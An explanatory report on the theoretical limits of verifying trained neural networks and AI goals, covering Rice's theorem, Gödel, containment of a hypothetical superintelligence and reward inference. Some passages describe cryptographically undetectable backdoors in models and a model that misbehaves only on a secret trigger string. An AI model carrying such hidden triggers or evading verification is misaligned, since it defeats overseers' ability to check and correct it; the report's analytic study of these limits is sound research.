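# Theoretical limits on verifying properties of learned programs

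## What it means to verify a learned program

Formal verification means proving that a computer program has a stated property, for example that it never divides by zero or always returns a correct answer. Testing, by contrast, means running the program on some inputs and looking at the results. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure sets automatically. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can verify such a program, and especially what goal it pursues.

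Some researchers argue that nobody could ever verify an AI system. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that any algorithm for certifying that highly general AI systems behave safely must make mistakes, miss some safe systems or take impractically long. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites mathematical hardness results to argue that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment (behaviour that accords with human intentions or values) across open-ended conditions of use. The results behind such claims come from computability theory (what algorithms can do at all), complexity theory (what they can do in reasonable time) and cryptography. These results rest on different assumptions, which the claim "AI cannot be verified" leaves out.

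### A program nobody wrote

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for words, and passes them through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A computer runs the network by carrying out these steps in order, so the network is a program in the everyday sense of the word.

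A network differs from ordinary software in how it is made. A programmer who writes a sorting routine starts from a specification (the same items, in ascending order) and chooses every line to meet it. For a network, people choose the arrangement of layers, a collection of examples and a training procedure, which then adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the examples. The examples are a partial specification, because they fix the desired output only for the inputs they include. A program produced this way is a learned program. In this report, training is called ordinary when it works by such small steps and nobody involved is trying to hide anything in the result.

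The post *Deep learning as program synthesis* recounts an experiment in which Power and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using around 30 per cent of the possible pairs. At first the network reproduced the training pairs but did no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, with the error on the training pairs already near its minimum, accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to almost perfect. Nanda and colleagues traced the computation and found that the network placed each number on a circle and added angles using trigonometric identities. A lookup table would have fit the training pairs equally well, so the pairs alone did not determine which program the network learned. The post also suggests, as a hypothesis, that deep learning in general searches for compact algorithms.

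### Properties, tests and proofs

A behavioural property of a program depends only on its output for each input, so if two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does. Giving the right remainder for every pair of inputs is a behavioural property. A structural property concerns how a program is built or how it computes. Adding by rotating around a circle is structural, because a lookup table can produce the same outputs without doing it. Gumbau Mezquita's example of a structural property is having a machine description with at most 100 states. He counts safety as behavioural because it concerns what a system does rather than its source code.

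Testing can verify a program if it has few enough possible inputs to try them all. The remainder task has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so running the network on all of them verifies it. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a machine checking a billion per second would need more than 580 years to test them all. Verifying a program with this many inputs or more requires reasoning that covers many inputs at once.

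A verifier is a procedure that takes a program and a property and returns a verdict. It is sound if it never approves a program that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every program that has it. A verifier can trivially be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by approving everything. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats soundness and completeness as the most important way to classify verification methods from a safety perspective. It also warns that some methods claimed to be both sound and complete rely on solvers whose shortcuts may break soundness.

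Verification also depends on how much access the verifier has to the model. With black-box access, it can only run the model on inputs of its choice. With white-box access, it has what *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls a "complete explicit description" of the model, including its weights. An example from Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) illustrates the difference, although she uses it for another purpose. Consider programs that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A program counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The programs with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that makes no query in that gap cannot tell them apart. Agarwal derives from this a general barrier, which she describes as independent of computing power, that no sound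 verifier with a finite number of queries is complete. The barrier applies to verifiers that learn about the program only through queries, whereas one that reads the weights can look up θ and compare it with 0.05.

### A property proved for every input

The following network, which *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) uses as an illustration, has two inputs and a single ReLU:

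f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose both inputs range from 0 to 1 and we want to verify that the output never exceeds 1. Sampling cannot prove this because there are infinitely many inputs. But the ReLU has only two modes, and in each the network is a linear formula.

- Where x₁ ≤ x₂, the difference x₁ − x₂ is zero or negative and the ReLU outputs 0. Then f = x₂, which is at most 1.
- Where x₁ > x₂, the ReLU passes the difference through unchanged. Then f = x₂ + x₁ − x₂ = x₁, which is at most 1.

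The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. The network computes the larger of its inputs. The method applies to networks whose input space divides into regions with a linear formula on each, a general class described in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019). The usual task, as stated in *Fast and Complete* (2020), is to prove or disprove that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a bounded region. Here, the quantity that must be nonnegative is 1 − f. Because the property is behavioural, it also holds for the second network, x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which has different weights but the same outputs.

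Faster methods give up completeness. One of them, interval bound propagation, passes only a lowest and a highest possible value through the network. For the network above, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and adding x₂ gives a range from 0 to 2. The true range is 0 to 1. The method overestimates because it treats the ReLU term and x₂ as independent, although the ReLU term must be small when x₂ is large. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property, so a sound verifier that relies on it cannot approve the network, even though the network satisfies the property.

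Agarwal ran this method on a slightly larger case: a trained network with two inputs and one layer of 32 ReLUs, whose output was supposed to stay at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval bounds certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the square but failed on the whole square, where the guaranteed lower bound was 0.0002. This shows only that interval bounds could not certify the whole square, although she presents it as confirming that full certification is impossible. Each ReLU in that layer draws one line across the plane of inputs, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces, so the piece-by-piece method would determine whether the output stays at or above 0.5 with at most 529 small checks. The difficulty grows with the size of the network, because each additional ReLU can double the number of on-off patterns, giving as many as 1,024 for ten ReLUs and more than 10³⁰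 for a hundred.

### Which programs, and which inputs

A claim that verification is impossible may concern all programs or a single one. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper who reads programs and decides which may run, under rules such as "never open the safe". He proves that no checkable set of rules approves every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. As he notes, this is a worst-case result. It shows that every method fails on some program, but not how common such programs are. Großmann attaches the same caveat to the results he lists. Such a theorem also doesn't identify a particular program that nobody can ever verify. Gumbau Mezquita allows that one fixed, finite system may be verifiable at one instant. He objects to any method meant to verify all such systems, and to any guarantee meant to hold after a system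 changes itself.

A single program can also be hard to verify, for a different reason. Pérez-Acle describes one that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so verifying it would require proving the conjecture. That is still an open problem in number theory, though no known theorem rules out a proof.

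The other ambiguity is whether a property must hold for every input or only for typical ones. If a model passes all of 3,000 tests drawn at random from the inputs it will meet in use, elementary statistics gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than about one such input in a thousand. This reasoning works for any program that finishes its runs, however opaque, so undecidability is no obstacle to it. But a system that handles a million requests a day could fail almost a thousand times daily and still fit the estimate. The estimate also does not cover inputs unlike those in the sample, such as the ones an attacker would choose.

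### Four meanings of "cannot be verified"

In the strongest sense, a property that cannot be verified is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm stops with the right answer in every case. A weaker notion than decidable is confirmable, which means that some algorithm eventually confirms every true case but may run forever on false ones. In Pérez-Acle's safe example, seeing a program open the safe confirms a violation, but a thousand steps without one don't show that the next step will be safe, so violations are confirmable and safety is not.

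A question can also be decidable but intractable, meaning that an algorithm can answer it but takes too long. An algorithm is usually called efficient if its running time stays below some fixed power of the size of the problem. School multiplication is efficient because multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit steps, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Checking every on-off pattern of a network's ReLUs is not efficient, because each added ReLU may double the work.

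Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show both senses in one family of ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer. They consider whether any input from a given region can lead to an output in a given target region. For a single run of the network, this problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. No efficient algorithm is known for any of these problems, and most specialists think none exists. If the network's output can be fed back in as input any number of times, the problem becomes undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita calls both obstacles "unverifiability". The word fits, but it obscures a practical difference, since more computing power or a smaller network can help with intractability but cannot make an undecidable question decidable.

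The third sense is that someone has hidden the answer using cryptography. This relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying the primes 1931 and 3571 on paper takes a minute and gives 6,895,601. Recovering the primes by trial division takes nearly three hundred attempts, and every two further digits multiply the attempts by about ten. Better methods exist, but nobody has published an efficient one for ordinary computers. A one-way function must be hard to reverse on random inputs, not just on a few awkward ones, according to *Lecture 4* (Moraitaki and Pulling, 2026), notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning. One-way functions are widely believed to exist, but nobody has proved it, and it would not follow even from a proof that NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithms.

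Cryptographers use one-way functions to build objects that are computationally indistinguishable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. Suppose a string of a million bits came either from coin flips or from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. With a 128-bit seed, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. An unlimited computer could try every seed and would almost never be wrong about the source, but if the generator is secure, an efficient algorithm does hardly better than guessing. An undetectable backdoor applies the same idea to models. It is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on special inputs and that no efficient algorithm can detect, in the strongest version even with white-box access. Whether a model contains such a backdoor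 still has a definite answer, which whoever planted it knows.

Finally, "cannot be verified" may mean only that nobody has done it yet, because the tools are too slow or no one has specified the property precisely enough to check. Better methods may remove this kind of limit. Agarwal lists as an open question how large a set of inputs a sound and fast verifier could cover for current language models.

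### The argument under examination

With the terms in place, the general case against verifying the goals of AI systems looks like this:

1. A trained network is a program.
2. Its goal is a non-trivial property of its behaviour, one that some programs have and others lack.
3. No method decides such properties for all programs (this is Rice's theorem, from 1953), or cryptography can hide them.
4. So nobody can verify a trained network's goal.

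Premise 1 is true in the everyday sense, but the undecidability results apply only to classes of programs that can carry out any computation, without limits on time or memory. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models do not strictly belong to such a class, because they take in a bounded amount of text and calculate with finite precision. The networks that Bournez and colleagues prove undecidable do belong, because they run without end and store an unlimited memory in the digits of a single number, which requires exact arithmetic. A defender of the argument would have to show that the system in question, together with any loop and outside storage around it, is also of this kind. Otherwise only the intractability results apply, and they support a weaker conclusion.

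Premise 2 requires a definition of "goal" under which every program either has a given goal or lacks it, and a proof that whether a program has the goal depends only on its outputs. If a goal is partly a fact about how the network computes, as the trigonometric method was, Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Großmann argues first that human values and intentions do not supply a unique, stable target for alignment, and then that verifying alignment runs into computational limits. The first argument creates a difficulty for the second, because a theorem about properties applies only once someone has defined the property.

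Premise 3 combines two claims that need separate support. The claim about decidability matters in practice only if training produces networks that are hard to verify, which a worst-case theorem does not show. The claim about cryptography requires either someone who deliberately hides something in a network or a reason to think that ordinary training can leave things equally well hidden by accident.

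The conclusion needs a further premise, because "no method works for all programs" does not imply "no method works for this one". For example, the network that computes the larger of two numbers is a program, and "never exceeds 1" is a non-trivial property of its behaviour, yet two lines of algebra verify it. Applying the conclusion to a particular trained network requires showing that this network is among the hard cases and that its developers could not have trained a more tractable one to do the same work. Even then, the theorems do not rule out a verifier that is sound but not complete. Pérez-Acle makes this point about his gatekeeper, who does not have to classify every program and can admit only those that come with a proof.

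## Rice's theorem and the undecidability of program behaviour

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice later extended this result to almost every question about what a program does. Both results concern programs that have no limit on time or memory and are written in a Turing-complete language, which is one that can express any computation. Most everyday programming languages are Turing-complete if one ignores the finite memory of real machines.

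### The halting problem

A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input. Suppose a program D takes any program and any input, always stops, and correctly reports whether the program would stop on that input. D could then be used to build a second program, G, which takes a program p and runs D to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. G loops forever if D reports that p stops, and stops if D reports that it doesn't.

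Suppose a program D could correctly decide whether any program stops on a given input. We could then write a program G that takes a program's text, uses D to check whether that program stops when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When G runs on its own text, it loops forever if D's answer is that it stops, and it stops if D's answer is that it loops forever. D is wrong either way, so no such program exists. The argument assumes nothing about how D works, so it applies to every method of analysis, however clever.

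Anyone can still confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but no algorithm can eventually confirm every program that runs forever. If one existed, it could be run alongside any program, a few steps of each at a time. Eventually either the program would halt or the algorithm would confirm that it never does, which would decide the halting problem.

### Rice's theorem and its proof

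On each input, a program either produces an output or runs forever. The function it computes is the complete list of these results. According to Rice's theorem, for any non-trivial property of such functions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has that property.

The proof turns each halting question into a question about behaviour. Take the rule "never open the safe", and let M be any program and w any input. Write a new program T that ignores its own input and does two things in order:

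1. Simulate M on w, with no outside effects.
2. If the simulation stops, open the safe.

T reaches its second step, opening the safe, only if M halts on w, so T is safe exactly when M runs forever on w. Writing T takes only some copying, and nobody has to run it. An algorithm that correctly classified every program as safe or unsafe could therefore be applied to T to determine whether M halts on w, but no algorithm can do this for every M and w.

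The same construction works for any non-trivial property P. Suppose the silent program, which runs forever on every input, lacks P (if it has P, the argument applies to the opposite property). Some program q has P, because P is non-trivial. Let T simulate M on w and then behave like q. If M halts, T computes the same function as q and has P. If M doesn't halt, T computes the same function as the silent program and lacks P. An algorithm that decides P would therefore again decide whether M halts on w.

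The proof requires P to be a behavioural property. The Alignment Forum post *Rice's theorem* gives halting within five steps as an example of a structural property, which the theorem does not cover. Running a program for five steps shows whether it has this property, and two programs that compute the same function may differ on it.

### What a finite record can settle

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always decides correctly whether a program obeys a rule. It leaves open whether an algorithm could at least confirm every program that obeys the rule, or every program that breaks it. Pérez-Acle answers this question for three rules. The first prohibits opening the safe. The second, confidentiality, requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it received. The third, responsiveness, requires a program to eventually answer every request.

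| Rule | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Keep the secret out of the report | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The first row has a "No" because confirming that the program T above is safe would mean confirming that M never halts.

For confidentiality, take a program that simulates M on w and then publishes its secret, which is 0 or 1. If M never halts, the reports for both secrets stay empty and the secret is secure. Confirming compliance would therefore confirm that M never halts, which no procedure can do in general. Leaks cannot be confirmed in general either. Two reports that differ prove a leak, but when one is merely shorter so far, the program may have finished or may only be slow. Suppose a program publishes 0 at once when its secret is 0, but when its secret is 1 it first simulates M on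 w and then publishes 0. If M never halts, the second report stays empty forever and the program leaks, so confirming the leak would confirm that M never halts. This result about leaks depends on the observer seeing the order of published values but not their timing, as in Pérez-Acle's model.

Similarly, neither failures of responsiveness nor compliance with it can be confirmed in general. A program that simulates M on w before answering any request answers no request exactly when M never halts, so failures are not confirmable. A second program shows that compliance is not confirmable either. It treats each request as a number n, simulates M on w for n steps, loops forever if M has halted by then, and otherwise answers. It therefore answers every request exactly when M never halts.

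A theorem by Rice and Norman Shapiro explains the pattern. Call a function a finite piece of another if it gives the same outputs on finitely many inputs and no output on any others. The Rice–Shapiro theorem implies that if a property is confirmable, a function has it exactly when some finite piece of that function does. "Returns 7 on input 3" meets this condition. "Never returns an odd number" does not, because the function that never returns an output has this property and is a finite piece of every function, so the condition would require every function to have it.

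Pérez-Acle proves a counterpart of Rice's theorem for a program's observable behaviour, including the actions it takes while running. He advises people who write rules for AI agents to require observable actions, such as calling an audit procedure on a particular input, because a single finite record can then establish compliance. The advice is sound but limited, because most of what people want from a safe system concerns what it will never do.

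### Claims about advanced AI

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. It describes the AI as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world. Containing the AI requires a procedure that decides whether running R on D would harm people, and blocks the run if and only if it would.

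They then define a program called HaltHarm, which takes a machine and an input, runs the machine on that input, and then executes an instruction that harms humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide harm for all programs and inputs, because it would also solve the halting problem. To extend this result to a superintelligence, they assume that its program can simulate any other program and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

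The theorem is correct, but it applies to a demanding definition of containment, under which the procedure must allow every harmless run. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that, in practice, the best achievable result is a small but positive error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful. That holds for a procedure that must always reach a verdict, but a sound but incomplete procedure never has to let a harmful program through.

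HaltHarm is also a single, fixed program, and the undecidable question is which of its inputs lead to harm. It is not safe on all inputs, because some machines halt. A system that can simulate any program can still be verifiable. For example, an interpreter for a language without the harmful instruction can carry out any computation, and its code shows that it never executes that instruction. The argument therefore requires a stronger assumption than Alfonseca and colleagues state, namely that some inputs lead the system through an arbitrary computation to a harmful act. They could reply that a system useful against epidemics or climate change must have powers that can also do harm. That is plausible, but it is a claim about usefulness and does not follow from computability theory.

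They also dismiss formal verification because, they argue, it handles only highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language. But the language does not determine how hard a given program is to verify. A reply in the forum thread *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* gives the example of a program consisting of "return 0", which anyone can prove halts, whatever language it is written in.

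Gumbau Mezquita defines alignment as a non-trivial property of the function a system computes, so Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that works for all systems. He then considers choosing a formal system of axioms and rules in advance and proving safety within it. He argues that any formal system able to describe a general AI must include the arithmetic of whole numbers. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system that includes this arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. By contrast, Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement in the elementary algebra of real numbers, and Gumbau Mezquita places narrow, verifiable AI within that algebra.

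He claims that every verifier works either over an infinite domain, where Rice's and Gödel's theorems block it, or over a finite one, where its certificate does not generalise. The network that computes the larger of two numbers is a counterexample, because two lines of algebra verified it for infinitely many inputs. He could answer that this network is narrow AI and that his theorem concerns systems that can express any computation, but he would then have to show that a particular AI is such a system.

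Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, also start from Gödel and Turing, and argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. An expressive system can run computations that nobody can predict, but much of what it does may still be easy to predict. For example, an interpreter for a Turing-complete language reliably prints 4 when a program tells it to add 2 and 2.

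### From every program to this program

Undecidability applies only to infinite families of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" answers correctly. Pérez-Acle's program, for example, opens the safe if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody knows whether it is safe, but one of those two programs gives the right answer. So the safety of one fixed network is never strictly undecidable, provided that safety has a precise definition. The answer may still be unknown, or a particular formal system may contain no proof of it.

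Testing does not show whether the Goldbach program will ever open the safe. Pérez-Acle ran it for a million steps, and it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without opening the safe. Mathematicians know of no exception to the conjecture below 4 × 10¹⁸, so much longer tests would pass too. Pérez-Acle also ran a program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million. It opened the safe at step 1,001, so the test catches violations that come early enough.

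In any formal system whose proofs a computer can check and which proves only true statements about programs, some safe programs have no proof of safety. If every safe program had one, an algorithm could confirm safety by going through all possible proofs one by one, but safety is not confirmable. This result is a version of Gödel's theorem.

Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a program. It searches through all proofs for one that establishes its own safety, and it opens the safe if it finds one. A theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can work with its own text. If the system contained the proof, the program would open the safe, and the system would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, the search never ends, and the safe stays closed. He built these programs for four simple sound checkers, which were between 64 and 409 characters long. Each program was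 a little under a thousand characters longer than its checker. None of the checkers approved the program built against it, and none of the programs opened the safe within 100,000 steps.

But the reasoning in the last paragraph is itself a proof that the program is safe. It assumes that the formal system proves only true statements, which, by Gödel's second theorem, the system cannot prove about itself. A stronger system can include that assumption and prove the program safe, though anyone who accepts the stronger system needs a reason to trust it. Unprovability is therefore always relative to a chosen system, and Gödel's theorem does not produce a program that no system can prove safe.

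An undecidable problem can still have solvable cases, as the busy beaver problem shows. A busy beaver is a Turing machine (a very simple abstract computer) that writes the most symbols before halting of any machine with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used them to illustrate how hard containment would be, noting that nobody had settled the five-state case and that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge settled it with a computer-checked proof. Its members used several methods to determine whether each five-state machine halts, and analysed a few difficult machines individually.

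*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, argues that particular programs can be verified even though no procedure works for all of them, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. According to CSER, it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, and programmers can write code to be easier to verify. The forum post *Design, Implement and Verify* adds that if Rice's theorem ruled out verified AI, it would seem to rule out all useful software. Programmers avoid the problem by developing a program together with an understanding of why it works.

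This reply is weaker for learned programs, because training does not produce an explanation of why the resulting program works. That makes trained networks harder to verify than well-designed software, but does not by itself make verification impossible.

Pérez-Acle also offers some evidence on how common hard programs are. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 per cent opened the safe. Among the longest unsafe programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent, a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent, and a 128-step test missed none. He concludes that hard cases are not typical and arise from programs designed to defeat the checker. This evidence is limited because he excluded programs whose behaviour his methods could not determine, and those are the most likely to be hard. We can also infer little from random sequences of instructions about the programs that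 training produces.

### Systems that always halt

The proofs all rely on a program that may run forever, so one response is to build only systems that halt. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can verify arbitrary AI systems and propose designing architectures that guarantee halting. In their scheme, a judge function determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input, and a system is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input.

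An ordinary feed-forward network always halts because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If the input is L bits long, a verifier can run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each result. Melo and colleagues concede that this is impractical for long inputs. They also suggest running the judge as part of the system and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default, which avoids the need to verify the network. The combined system then passes the judge on every input, provided that the network and the judge both halt. The remaining difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want.

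Loops remove the halting guarantee. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it produces an end marker, and nothing ensures that it will, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state and a penalty that grows with running time. The counter guarantees halting, but the penalty does so only if the system acts to minimise it, which is a behavioural claim that would itself need to be verified.

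They then claim that making halting decidable also makes other properties decidable, including alignment. This does not follow, as a small change to Pérez-Acle's responsiveness example shows. Let S be a program that takes a number n, simulates M on w for n steps, and then gives a forbidden output if M has stopped and an acceptable one if it hasn't. S halts on every input. If M stops after a million steps, S behaves well for every n below a million and badly for all other n. If M never stops, S always behaves well. S is therefore safe on all inputs exactly when M never halts, so no algorithm can decide the safety of every program of this form.

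Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield, and independently Grigori Tseitin, proved a theorem that generalises the example. If an algorithm decides some property of programs that always halt, then for each such program there is a cut-off after which changes in its outputs cannot change the verdict. A rule against ever giving a forbidden output has no such cut-off, because a program that has obeyed it so far might break it on the next input.

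Bounding the inputs restores decidability when the program always halts. If n cannot exceed some number N, a verifier can run S on each of the N + 1 possible inputs. Every run stops, so the verifier doesn't need to know in advance how long the runs will take. Bounded inputs are not enough without the guarantee of halting, because the program T in the proof of Rice's theorem ignores its input. The worked example that Melo and colleagues give needs both the fixed input length and the guarantee of halting. For an AI agent, the input includes every file, web page and message it reads while running. A limit on how much text the model can take in at once bounds this total only if the number of calls is also limited.

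Gumbau Mezquita gives a different answer to Melo and colleagues, based on a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot. In 1950, Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is a language for statements about objects and the relations between them, such as "every computer has a link to some other computer". A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with specified relations.

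The proof again starts from a machine M and constructs a sentence describing a complete record of M's run as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. The first row contains the starting position, each later row follows from the one before by M's rules, and M halts in some row. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts. The sentence is therefore false in every finite structure exactly when M never halts, and non-halting is not confirmable.

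Gumbau Mezquita takes the finite structures to represent possible hardware configurations. On this reading, no algorithm can certify that a safety property holds across all of them, even if each machine is finite and always halts. His argument has the same form as the example of S, with hardware size in place of n. Exhaustive search can settle each case, but no single bound covers them all. If the developers set a maximum size, only finitely many configurations remain and the problem becomes decidable. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for hardware of unlimited size, but Melo and colleagues need one only for an architecture with stated limits.

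Gumbau Mezquita's objection about self-modifying systems also applies here, since such a system may not keep the configuration its developers verified. He proves that no general method can predict which changes preserve safety. He notes that developers could instead stop the system after each change and verify the new version before it runs, though this delays the system. If every version stays within fixed limits on memory, inputs and running time, each check is decidable, but the number of cases can double with every additional bit of input.

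## Whether a goal is a property these theorems cover

Rice's theorem applies to a network's goal only if the network's outputs alone determine whether it has that goal. People use "goal" in at least three senses, and the theorem does not cover all of them.

### Three meanings of "goal"

A goal may be a disposition, meaning a pattern in what a system would do on every possible input. In this sense, a system has the goal of keeping a safe shut if no input would lead it to open the safe. This is a behavioural property, so Rice's theorem covers it for programs without limits on time or memory, once someone has specified exactly which outputs count as opening the safe.

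A goal may also mean the reward function that best explains a system's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the system wants more. Rice's theorem covers goals in this sense only if a fixed rule assigns one reward function to each pattern of behaviour. The theorem then applies because a program's outputs determine its reward function. If two sensible observers could assign different reward functions to the same behaviour, there is no single answer for an algorithm to find.

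Finally, a goal may be an internal state that drives choices, such as a stored description of an outcome that the system consults when it compares actions. This is a structural property, so Rice's theorem does not directly cover it, but it may still be undecidable. For example, a program could simulate a machine M on an input w and then consult a stored target to choose its action. The target influences a choice exactly when M halts, so no algorithm can tell for every program whether a stored target ever influences a choice. But that proof works only for one definition of an internal goal, and other structural properties, such as having at most 100 states, are easy to check. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an internal goal, so there is no general answer.

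### Hard cases

Two programs that always behave identically can have different internal states. For example, one might store a score for each action and take the action with the highest score, while the other stores the same scores with their signs reversed and takes the action with the lowest. The programs have the same dispositions, and any fixed rule that derives a reward function from behaviour gives them the same one. An engineer would probably say that they have the same goal and that one stores rewards and the other costs. A definition of a goal based on internal states must therefore specify which internal differences matter. Such differences can have practical consequences if developers retrain the programs, because the same training can change two mechanisms in different ways.

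A lookup table is a more extreme case. An agent that receives 20 yes-or-no signals can face 1,048,576 situations, and a table could list its action in each. The table has the same dispositions as the agent, but nothing in it represents an outcome or compares options, so it has no goal in the internal sense. It will still open the safe if one of its rows lists that action, so proving that a system has no internal goal would not prove it safe. With 100 signals, the table would need more than 10³⁰ rows, far more than any network can store. A network that handles that many situations well must use a more compact computation, though this need not involve a goal.

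Suppose that a model would open the safe only on receiving one particular 200-character string, and that nobody ever sends it. If a goal is a disposition, the model lacks the goal of keeping the safe shut, because one possible input leads it to open the safe. Whether the model behaves well on every input it will actually receive depends on its surroundings as well as its program, since an attacker could send the string to one copy of the model and not another. The reward function that best explains the model depends on whether the rule for choosing it demands an exact fit or tolerates a rare exception. The weights contain whatever computation recognises the string, but a definition of an internal goal would have to specify whether that computation is a second goal or a malfunction.

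### One behaviour, several reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why it is hard to find a rule that maps behaviour to reward. They ask how a machine could learn what people want by watching them act. They represent a person's behaviour as a policy π, which specifies an action for each situation, and split it into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner captures the person's mistakes and biases, and turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer cannot help.

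Consider someone who takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. At least three pairs fit this policy:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for taking the umbrella in rain or leaving it in dry weather, 0 otherwise |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for taking the umbrella in rain or leaving it in dry weather, 0 otherwise |
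| Indifferent: follows a fixed habit whatever the rewards | 0 for every action |

Under these pairs of planner and reward function, the person always gets what they want, always fails to get it, or wants nothing. Every reward function fits the policy, because an indifferent planner produces the same actions whatever the rewards are. Acting on the wrong reward function could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to a machine that does not know the true reward function. Whatever the machine does, under some reward function its shortfall from the best possible outcome is at least half the worst shortfall it could have caused.

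Following Occam's razor, scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any pair that fits the policy produces it when the planner acts on the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table, so these pairs are among the simplest that fit. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a short instruction, so any sensible pair (p, R) has about the same complexity as (−p, −R), which fits the same behaviour with the opposite reward.

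"About the same" means equal up to a constant that depends on the programming language. The usual formal version of Occam's razor halves a theory's weight for every extra bit of length, so a ten-bit difference could still favour one sign by about a thousand to one, but the choice of language could decide which sign.

They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the pair people would find sensible is more complex than the ones in the table. They note that a sensible pair must capture how strong each human bias is, that people disagree about what is rational, and that philosophers and economists have not found a simple method. This evidence suggests that the sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest program that produces the person's behaviour. If people really do pursue rewards in a biased way, that program may contain the sensible pair, and the pairs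 in the table would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. This objection doesn't affect the problem of the reversed sign, which doesn't depend on which pair is simplest.

The pairs in the table predict the same action in every possible situation, so no experiment on behaviour could distinguish them. Rival physical laws, by contrast, usually make different predictions about experiments that nobody has done. This difference is a reply to a critic who says that the argument proves too much, since one could also explain every physical event by a law stating that exactly these events happen, yet nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics.

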